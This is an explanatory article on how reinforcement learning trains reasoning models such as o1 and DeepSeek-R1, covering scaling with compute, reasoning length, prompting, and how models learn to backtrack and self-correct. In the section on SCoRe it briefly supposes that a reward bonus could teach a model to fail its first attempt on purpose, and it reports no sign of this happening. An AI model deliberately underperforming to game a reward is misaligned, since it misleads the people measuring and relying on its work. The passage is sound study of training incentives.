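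OpenAI also had human raters compare anonymous responses from GPT-4o and o1-preview to difficult open-ended prompts. The raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. At an OpenAI event in October 2024, one of o1's developers named personal writing and text editing as tasks where reasoning does not help or even hurts a little.

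Noam Brown, another of the developers, suggests why in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Longer thinking helps most when a solution is hard to find but easy to recognise, as in a Sudoku, and does not help someone recall a forgotten fact, such as the capital of Bhutan. If biology questions depend more on recall, that may also explain why biology gained least, but OpenAI did not test this.

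### Is the gain only more text?

Reasoning models write far more than chat models, so the extra tokens alone might explain the difference. DeepSeek examined this with 366 problems from 93 mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them, using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, which is enough for a worked solution, so the test compared long reasoning with short reasoning.

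DeepSeek then gave GPT-4o more tokens by taking a majority vote over 16 responses. At 711 tokens each, the 16 responses used about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used, but the vote barely improved the score. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 responses raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single response.

According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, voting among GPT-4o's responses helps so little because independent samples cannot build on one another. If R1's first 3,000 tokens show that an approach fails, the model can use that result when generating the next 5,000. GPT-4o generates its sixteenth response from the question alone, without using the first fifteen.

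This is only part of the explanation, because voting also discards correct answers whenever a wrong one is more common. A reliable checker can find a correct answer even when it is rare. For example, OpenAI gave o1 further training in programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The model scored 213 points with the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000 submissions per problem. DeepSeek's test therefore shows that GPT-4o could not catch up through more samples and a vote, but it doesn't show how far GPT-4o would get with more samples and a good checker.

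Voting also improves the trained models, raising R1 from 79.8% to 86.7% on AIME and o1 from 74.4% to 83.3%. Both gains were larger than that of GPT-4o, whose most common answer to these problems was rarely correct.

### Models with the same base

GPT-4o and R1 come from different companies and different base models, so reinforcement learning is only one of many differences between them. The same may be true of GPT-4o and o1, whose base model OpenAI has not disclosed. DeepSeek-V3 is a closer match for R1, because DeepSeek built both from DeepSeek-V3-Base:

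| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (%) | 43.2 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The gains are largest in contest mathematics and programming, where DeepSeek did most of its reinforcement learning. It did little on software engineering, because testing each attempt took too long, and R1 improved much less there. Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. On the law questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, R1 scored 66.7% against V3's 55.1%, a bigger gain than on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions. DeepSeek was surprised by similar improvements in the humanities and social sciences, and guessed that a long chain of thought helps the model understand the question.

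Leaked test questions do not explain the gap. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, while V3 averaged 22% and GPT-4o averaged 13%. The exam had only 15 questions, but R1's lead over V3 was wider than on the 2024 problems.

However, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on reasoning written by a model from the R1 series, a method known as distillation. When DeepSeek tested this method on an older model, V2.5, accuracy on a set of MATH problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the average response grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 37.4% with hardly any extra length. V3's 39.2% on AIME therefore partly reflects another model's reinforcement learning, so the comparison with R1 probably understates what the training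 adds. On the other hand, DeepSeek limited V3's responses in that test to 8,192 tokens, fewer than R1's average on the contest problems, which may have lowered V3's score.

R1-Zero offers a cleaner comparison because its prompt asked for reasoning throughout training. The model scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 with prompting alone, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 77.9%.

DeepSeek also tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematical base model. Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training text could not have contained o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

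### Better reasoning or longer reasoning?

Reasoning training might help a model use each token better, or it might let the model make use of more tokens. Toby Ord tried to separate these effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted the accuracy of Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 against the number of tokens it wrote, and drew a trend line through the points. The gain at equal length is the vertical distance from that line down to the point for an earlier model without reasoning training, nicknamed Sonnet 3.6. The rest of the improvement comes from longer responses.

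| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam | 4 | 45 |

On the MATH problems, Sonnet 3.7's responses had up to 30 times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6's. Ord assumes that Sonnet 3.7 started from Sonnet 3.6, which Anthropic has not confirmed. If Anthropic had also improved the starting model, even less of the gain at equal length would be due to reinforcement learning.

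Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to longer output and half to better reasoning. Its post, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, compared Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7 when the newer model's separate reasoning stage was switched off. Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much text, so the comparison credited some of the effect of length to better reasoning. The post also compares the whole gain with the effect of more pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. On three similar benchmarks, early reasoning models improved about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have achieved.

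Ord's split matters most to whoever pays for the answers, since 30 times the tokens cost about 30 times as much on every question. Both columns count towards what training adds to prompting, because the ability to use a long chain of thought is itself a result of the training. Giambattista Parascandolo, one of o1's developers, said at the OpenAI event that earlier GPT models would solve roughly the same problems given months as given milliseconds, so the split does not mean that a model without this training could have made the same gain just by writing more.

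### The two scaling curves

OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on AIME against training compute and against test-time compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Both plots look like straight lines, but the line for test-time compute is steeper. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) estimates from the plots that a hundredfold increase in training compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%.

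At those rates, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises accuracy about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. OpenAI's later model o3 fits this pattern, since it had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens.

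The effects of training and test-time compute may overlap. R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. If o1's did too, the training curve already includes some of the benefit of extra test-time compute, and better reasoning accounts for less of the improvement than the slope suggests.

Neither line can stay straight, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to their own training runs:

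$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*C* is the training compute and *R*_C is the pass rate it produces on held-out problems. *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the pass rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and *B* is 1. The model reaches 40% at *C*_mid. Ten times that compute brings it to about 56%, and a hundred times brings it to only 59.6%. The middle of such a curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis, so a straight stretch like OpenAI's gives little idea of where the ceiling is.

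The researchers used more than 400,000 chip-hours on these experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion weights and mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. The ceiling depended on the training method. Higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, and replacing DAPO's objective with either of two newer ones also raised it substantially. Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO's designers objected to, made little difference.

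A larger model in the same study had a higher ceiling. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also found that larger models learned more from the same amount of compute, across sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. It describes progress with a power law, a curve without the S shape, but Khatri and colleagues found that an S-curve fitted their runs more reliably.

### How far can the training scale?

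At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total training compute because it made up such a small share. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning compute at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. By July 2025, a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total compute by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord concluded in November 2025 that the gains available for little extra total compute were nearly over. Epoch AI had reached a similar view in *How far can reasoning models scale*, after the release of o3. It expected tenfold increases every few months to run into the limits of total training compute, perhaps within a year, and growth then to slow to about fourfold a year.

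These forecasts are about compute, but better methods can get more from the same amount, as the higher performance ceilings in Khatri and colleagues' experiments show. Developers can also shift compute between stages of training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on training a smaller model further after pretraining.

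Reinforcement learning runs have grown since R1-Zero. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives a cost of $2.6 million for the larger model's reinforcement learning, about 13 times R1-Zero's. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts, compared with 512 for R1-Zero. The rollouts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, while DeepSeek cut off R1-Zero's longest responses at 65,536. Generating the rollouts took 43.8% of the compute, updating the weights took 43.5%, and grading took 12.7%.

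The effect of reinforcement learning on the overall pace of AI progress is harder to determine. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But o1 came out five months after the estimated turning point, so publicly released reasoning models cannot explain the start of the acceleration.

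### How long the model reasons

A majority vote uses the same number of samples for every question, but R1 adjusts the length of its reasoning without being told to. During training, an attempt at a hard problem was more likely to earn the reward if it checked its work or tried another approach. R1 used fewer than 100 tokens for questions like 1 + 1, under 7,000 for the easier problems in DeepSeek's contest set and more than 18,000 for the hardest. The contest figures cover only correct responses, so those for the hardest problems are based on relatively few responses.

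The adjustment is far from perfect, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model still uses more tokens than it needs on simple questions. DeepSeek suspects that explicitly training a model to budget its tokens would widen the difference in token use between easy and hard questions.

At the October 2024 event, an OpenAI researcher said that o1 itself determined how long to reason, but that users might later get a setting for it. Such settings soon became common, which made it possible to draw test-time curves for a single model. Ord finds that many of these curves climb about as steeply as o1's, although some level off earlier, depending on the model and the test. More training shifts the whole curve. GPT-5 matched o3 on GPQA Diamond and on a software-engineering benchmark with about a third of the tokens, so a high-effort setting on an older model may be a poor substitute for a newer model.

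Developers can also cap the length of a model's reasoning. In most of their training runs, Khatri and colleagues stopped the reasoning at 12,288 tokens by inserting a phrase that ends it, and the model then had to answer. This kept training stable and affordable, and gave the model practice at answering from an unfinished chain of thought.

### Prompting a model that already reasons

Worked examples, which made chain-of-thought prompting well known, can hurt a reasoning model's performance. DeepSeek found that they consistently made R1 perform worse, and advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the answer format. It does not explain the effect, but one plausible reason is that worked examples usually contain short, tidy solutions, which the model may copy instead of using the longer reasoning that reinforcement learning favoured. Moreover, R1-Zero's training prompt contained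 a question and an instruction but no examples.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt is also much less useful now. Hongyu Ren, another of o1's developers, advised against it because the model already reasons before it answers. Extra context can still help, since the model then doesn't have to use its reasoning to guess what the user wants.

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction on models available in mid-2025. Reasoning models gained only marginally from it and took 20% to 80% longer to respond. Models without reasoning training improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more from one attempt to the next, so they sometimes failed questions they had answered correctly every time without the instruction.

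## How could training teach a model to leave a failing line of reasoning?

A language model cannot delete what it has written, so a mistake in its chain of thought stays in the text from which it computes every later token. If it writes that 17 × 6 is 92 and uses that value, its total will be wrong even if the rest of its arithmetic is correct. To recover, the model has to write a correction, such as that 17 × 6 is 102, and then continue from the new value.

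Hunter Lightman, one of o1's developers, told Sequoia Capital that he had doubted he would ever see a language model leave a failing line of reasoning, because such models only predict one token after another.

### How errors add up

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose the model notices 80% of its errors, goes back, and gets those steps right on the second try. Only 1% of steps stay wrong, and the chance of success rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

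This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that retries take no extra computation and always work, and that the model never discards a correct step. The last two assumptions have little effect on the result. If a retry fails as often as a first try, the chance of success is 81%. If the model also discards one correct step in ten, the chance falls only to 79%, because the model usually gets the step right again when it redoes it.

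Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the sum around. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls to *s* is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of completing a run without an error drops below one half after 14 steps. At 99%, that takes 69 steps. Catching most errors therefore helps as much as making each step much more accurate.

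The same researchers found that independence is the weakest assumption. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start. It fell further as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no better at withstanding those errors. The researchers suspect that this comes from training on text prediction, since the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

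*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect on GPQA Diamond science questions. When a model answered wrongly in a conversation that already contained wrong answers, it repeated one of them more than 75% of the time. Models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one.

Reasoning models did not have this weakness in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where their accuracy did not depend on errors in earlier turns. But those errors were in previous answers, not in the chain of thought the model was still writing, so the result is only indirect evidence about recovery within a chain.

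### Why a reward for the final answer can favour recovery

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* points out that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so fine-tuning on them gives a model few examples of recovery. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own rollouts, which contain its own mistakes and any recoveries it happens to make. For example, a group of 16 rollouts for one question might include eight in which the model checks its work and starts again when something looks wrong, and eight in which it carries straight on. If four of the rollouts with checking and two of the others reach the right answer, GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The advantages add up to about +2.07 for the rollouts with checking and −2.07 for the others. Training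 therefore makes checking more likely, although the program that assigns the reward ignores the reasoning.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when a rollout recovers from a mistake and succeeds, the mistake is reinforced too. Failed rollouts discourage the mistake, but this pressure weakens as the model gets better at recovering, and it vanishes once a rollout with the mistake is as likely to succeed as one without it. After that, an outcome reward no longer trains the model to get the step right the first time, unless recovering makes it run out of tokens.

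### The "aha moment"

The best-known example of the behaviour comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. DeepSeek calls it an "aha moment". The question asks for the sum of the real solutions, when *a* > 1, of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$$

Squaring both sides gives *a* − √(*a* + *x*) = *x*². Isolating the remaining root and squaring again gives

$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + a^2 - a = 0$$

This looks like a dead end, because it is a fourth-degree equation in *x*, and the general formula for those is extremely unwieldy. The way out is to treat *a* as the unknown, since the equation is only quadratic in *a*:

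$$a^2 - (2x^2+1)\,a + x^4 - x = 0$$

The quantity under the root in the quadratic formula is (2*x*² + 1)² − 4(*x*⁴ − *x*), which simplifies to (2*x* + 1)². Because this is a perfect square, the equation factors:

$$(a - x^2 - x - 1)(a - x^2 + x) = 0$$

If the second factor is zero, then *a* − *x*² = −*x*. But *a* − *x*² equals √(*a* + *x*), which can't be negative, and *x* can't be negative either, because the original equation makes it a square root. That leaves only *x* = 0, which would make *a* zero as well. The first factor gives *x*² + *x* + 1 − *a* = 0, and its only non-negative root is

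$$x = \frac{\sqrt{4a-3}-1}{2}$$

This is the only real solution, so it is also the sum. For *a* = 3 it gives *x* = 1, and √(3 − √4) = 1.

*DeepSeek-R1* prints only an excerpt of the model's attempt. The model squares twice and reaches the fourth-degree equation. After a gap in the excerpt, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then goes back to the original equation and starts squaring again before the excerpt ends. The model clearly drops one line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point, but it isn't clear that it is correcting a mistake, because the equation it had reached was right and the new attempt begins with the same step. The excerpt doesn't show whether the restart led to the factoring above or to the correct answer.

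### Signs of the behaviour in o1 and R1-Zero

OpenAI said that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" through reinforcement learning, and published several chains of thought as examples. OpenAI did not report how often the model corrected its mistakes.

In the Sequoia interview, Lightman said the team had trained a model that scored higher on mathematics tests than any of its earlier systems. When the researchers read its chains of thought, they found places where it got stuck, wrote "Wait, this is wrong", and looked for another path. Noam Brown recalled that the team had discussed at length how to produce backtracking and self-correction. As a baseline, they then tried letting the model think for longer, and both appeared. This is the expected result if the reward argument is right, but the evidence is the recollections of people who built the model. OpenAI has also not disclosed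 whether o1's earlier fine-tuning included examples of backtracking.

DeepSeek measured how often R1-Zero, which had no such fine-tuning, used reflective words during training. Three experts chose ten words to count: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The number of times these words appeared rose five- to sevenfold.

The count is a rough measure. R1-Zero's responses became much longer during training, perhaps partly as a side effect of the GRPO formula, and longer responses contain more words of every kind. A rate per thousand tokens would be more informative. Words such as "but" and "however" are also common in text that doesn't correct anything, and a word count can't show whether the reflection improves the answers.

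The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. But the surge came around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length. Under the old limit, a model that started again late in a long attempt risked running out of tokens before it could give a correct answer and earn the reward. The new limit gave such attempts room to finish, so training could reinforce them. The surge may therefore be due more to the higher limit than to a sudden insight.

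### What the base model must already do

Reinforcement learning can reward a recovery only if the model sometimes produces one. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the two small base models described earlier on Countdown, the number puzzle. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a player can write (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Before this training, Qwen-2.5-3B already checked its work and backtracked, while Llama-3.2-3B hardly did. Both models started with similarly low scores and had the same training, 250 steps of PPO with four rollouts per puzzle. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

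The researchers looked for four habits in the models' responses: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, had more of these habits than the small one but still seldom backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the training examples, which showed chosen habits on Countdown puzzles. With this preparation, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. The result was the same when every example showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer. This makes sense if the fine-tuning only had to supply the habits, since the reward during reinforcement learning would teach the model which attempts succeed.

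Length alone did not help. Llama stayed at about 30–35% when the researchers replaced the example reasoning with an equal length of placeholder tokens or removed it entirely. The same changes harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the reasoning habits it already had.

In the model that had seen all four habits, training made verification and backtracking more common, while subgoals and working backwards declined. Countdown suits trial and error, so other tasks may favour other habits. The researchers therefore also prepared Llama without using the puzzle, by training it on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text rich in the four habits. A larger Qwen model had rewritten this text as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama then improved about as much as the smaller Qwen model. It gained little when prepared with control text that the same larger model had rewritten but that showed few of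 the habits, so the rewriting itself does not explain the improvement.

Counting the remarks in which a model rejects an attempt can understate how much it searches. Early in the experiment's training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it stopped writing them and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

R1-Zero's base model probably had some of these habits too. DeepSeek says the model's training text included a large volume of reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek collected the text before o1 came out, so the text didn't include o1's chains of thought.

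Other models can also correct errors without special training. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into the chains of thought of a range of open-weight models. The models often corrected the mistakes later in the same response, sometimes openly and sometimes without comment. Even models not fine-tuned for long chains of thought did so. The researchers conclude that reasoning training amplifies a trait the models already have.

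### Asking a model to correct itself

If a model is already able to leave a failing line of reasoning, a prompt might be enough to make it do so. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on models that predate o1. They had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review.

| Model and benchmark | First answer (%) | After one review (%) | After two reviews (%) |
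|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 answered only 200 of the questions, so its initial four-point drop amounts to eight answers. But all four models in the study lost accuracy on both benchmarks, and rewording the review prompt did not help.

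The models could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed its answer, it more often replaced a correct one with a wrong one than corrected a mistake. In the 20-step calculation, unnecessary retries did almost no harm because the model did as well on each new attempt as on the first. Here, asking the models to review their answers seems to have pushed them towards a different answer, whether or not the first was right.

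Earlier papers reported gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues trace some of them to the use of an answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With the key, GPT-4's score rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, but someone who already has the answers does not need the model. In a constrained writing task, the gain came from a first prompt that left out some of the instructions. When the researchers included them, the first draft scored 81.8% and the revision 75.1%. Having copies of a model debate each other did help, but with nine responses the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over the same number scored 88.2%.

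These results do not contradict Silver and colleagues. An artificial mistake in the middle of a solution may be easier for a model to spot than one of its own, which looked plausible when the model made it.

### Training a second attempt

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, a Google DeepMind paper from the same month as o1, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to correct its own mistakes, which prompting had failed to achieve. Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted a MATH problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and then attempted the problem again. It received the same instruction whether its first answer was right or wrong.

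| Training | First attempt (% correct) | Second attempt (% correct) | Wrong answers made right (% of all problems) | Right answers made wrong (% of all problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The fine-tuning used pairs of wrong and right solutions the model itself had produced, but it failed in two ways. The model got better at correcting the fixed set of mistakes in its training data, but worse at correcting the new ones it made as training went on. It also became so cautious that it often repeated its first solution with little or no change.

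Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt solves the first problem, because the model practises on its current mistakes, but not the second. A model can earn full reward on the training questions either by improving a poor first answer or by getting the answer right on the first attempt and repeating it. In the experiment, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon learned not to change its answer.

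SCoRe, the researchers' own method, has two stages. In the first, reinforcement learning rewards a correct second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can then earn more only by revising well. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also receives a bonus. With *r*₁ and *r*₂ equal to 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

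$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 1 + α, repeating a right answer earns 1, and spoiling a right answer costs α. With α above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more in total than two right ones, so the bonus could in principle teach the model to fail on purpose the first time. There is no sign that it did, because first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with the bonus and without it.

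Removing the bonus cut the gain from the first attempt to the second from 4.4 points to 2.6, and skipping the first stage cut it to 2.2. When the researchers trained on single attempts only, first attempts were correct 61.8% of the time, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points on the second.

Before training, the model scored 11.2 points lower on its second attempt than on its first. After training with SCoRe, it scored 4.4 points higher, a swing of 15.6 points. The model mainly learned to leave correct answers alone, which accounted for 14.4 of those points, while repairing more wrong answers added only 1.2. The 1.2 points slightly understate the improvement in repairs, since the trained model had fewer wrong answers left to fix. It repaired 14.5% of them, compared with 9.5% before.

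R1-Zero learned to write reflections without any such bonus, although DeepSeek, too, rewarded only the final answer of a single response. One plausible reason is that the whole chain of thought counts as one attempt, so a first draft within it gets no reward of its own. R1-Zero could also write tens of thousands of tokens, and it trained on many questions where the first approach was likely to fail. Nobody has isolated which of these differences matters.

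Later work gives each attempt its own credit. In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) let a model try a problem up to two or four times, with automatic feedback after each failure that the answer was wrong. A straightforward way to keep a successful second attempt from reinforcing a wrong first one is to compare first attempts only with other first attempts, and second attempts only with other second attempts. With Qwen3-4B on MATH problems and small mazes, this quickly improved first attempts but neglected second ones, because fewer and fewer rollouts got that far.

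The researchers therefore multiply the learning signal for each attempt by the estimated chance that all later attempts will fail. If second attempts succeed 80% of the time, first attempts get a weight of 0.2, while the last attempt always has a weight of 1. This produced the highest rate of success within two tries, mainly because second attempts improved.

On an artificial path-finding task, the simple version of separate credit did worse than ordinary GRPO, apparently because it penalised failed first attempts that helped the next one succeed. A failed line of reasoning can be useful in the same way when it rules out an approach, and rewarding the whole rollout preserves that benefit. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model can detect its own errors, which is the hardest part of recovery, because a program detects them and the model only has to fix them.

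### Searching from outside

Before reasoning models, researchers could also make a language model backtrack by controlling it with a program. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to play the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Each solution takes three equations. At every step, the program prompts the model for possible next equations, then has it rate three times whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the five most promising partial solutions and drops the rest. For crosswords, it instead follows one path until the model rates it as hopeless, then returns to the previous choice.

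| GPT-4 on 100 hard games | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 4 |
| Majority vote over 100 chains of thought | 9 |
| At least one of 100 chains of thought correct | 49 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one partial solution | 45 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74 |

In about 60% of the ordinary chains of thought, the first equation left numbers that could no longer make 24, but the model still wrote the other two equations.

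Tree of Thoughts relies on GPT-4 to judge its own work, but Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not do this reliably. The difference probably lies in the task. It is easy to try a few combinations to see whether three small numbers can make 24, but finding a flaw in the reasoning about a word problem may be as hard as solving it.

An outside program can delete a bad step from the text, which the model cannot do itself. The step is then no longer in the model's input, so it can't lead to further errors, but the model also can't learn from the failure. Gandhi and colleagues note that searches run this way usually don't use information from earlier attempts and so repeat work, much as independent samples do.

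Searching from outside the model also takes a lot of computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that Tree of Thoughts goes through about 70 partial solutions per game, with four calls to the model for each, or some 280 calls for a puzzle with three equations. Some versions need less computation. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports solving 81% of games with about 15,300 tokens, fewer than Tree of Thoughts used in the same comparison.

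For each kind of problem, someone still has to decide what counts as a step, how to rate a partial solution and how many to keep. Brown made a similar point in the Sequoia interview. The tree search that made AlphaGo strong at Go did not work for poker, whereas o1 uses the same general way of thinking for longer in many fields.

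## How often does the self-correction change the answer?

After writing "wait", a model may fix a mistake or only repeat what it has just done. Even when it does change its approach, accuracy rises only if a wrong answer becomes a right one.

Researchers measure the three in different ways. To count words, they need only a list, such as the "wait" and "but" that *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses for English. Finding a change of approach takes judgement, so *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.3-70B to look for phrases such as "alternatively" and decide whether each one started a new line of reasoning or was only a habit of style. To find corrected answers, *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark every place in a chain of thought where an answer appears, and a program to compare each answer with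 the right one. When people checked 426 of the marked answers, they agreed with about 94%.

### When a fresh start works better

DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1's chains of thought sometimes "become trapped in incorrect logic paths". As evidence, it cites the gap on AIME 2024 between R1's 79.8% score with one attempt (pass@1) and the 90.0% chance that at least one of 64 answers is right (pass@64). A majority vote scores 86.7%.

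The two 2024 AIME exams have 30 problems in total. R1 solved 27 of them at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) and about 24 in a single attempt (pass@1), so it failed about 11% of the time on those 27 problems. R1 can start again within a failing chain, but the failed reasoning stays in its input, whereas a new attempt starts from the question alone. If R1 always detected failing reasoning and recovered from it, its pass@1 would be close to its pass@64.

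Majority voting closes about two-thirds of the gap to 90% without a reliable checker, but closing the rest would take one. The gain from voting is much larger for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose score rises from 55.5% to 83.3%. It is one of several small models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on examples generated with R1.

### Leaving a good idea too early

Some chains of thought fail because the model drops an approach that would have worked. Wang and colleagues call this underthinking. They studied R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. On AIME 2024, wrong responses had on average 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more changes of approach.

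A model that has no idea how to solve a problem will also try one thing after another, which could explain those figures. To test this explanation, the researchers split each wrong response into its lines of reasoning, which they call thoughts. Two R1-Distill models, given the correct answer, then judged whether each thought could lead to it. In its first thought on one problem, QwQ correctly recognised that the equations resembled those of ellipses. It then went through 24 other thoughts and ended with a guess.

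The researchers turn this into a score, averaged over the *N* wrong responses:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-\frac{\hat{T}_i}{T_i}\Big)$$

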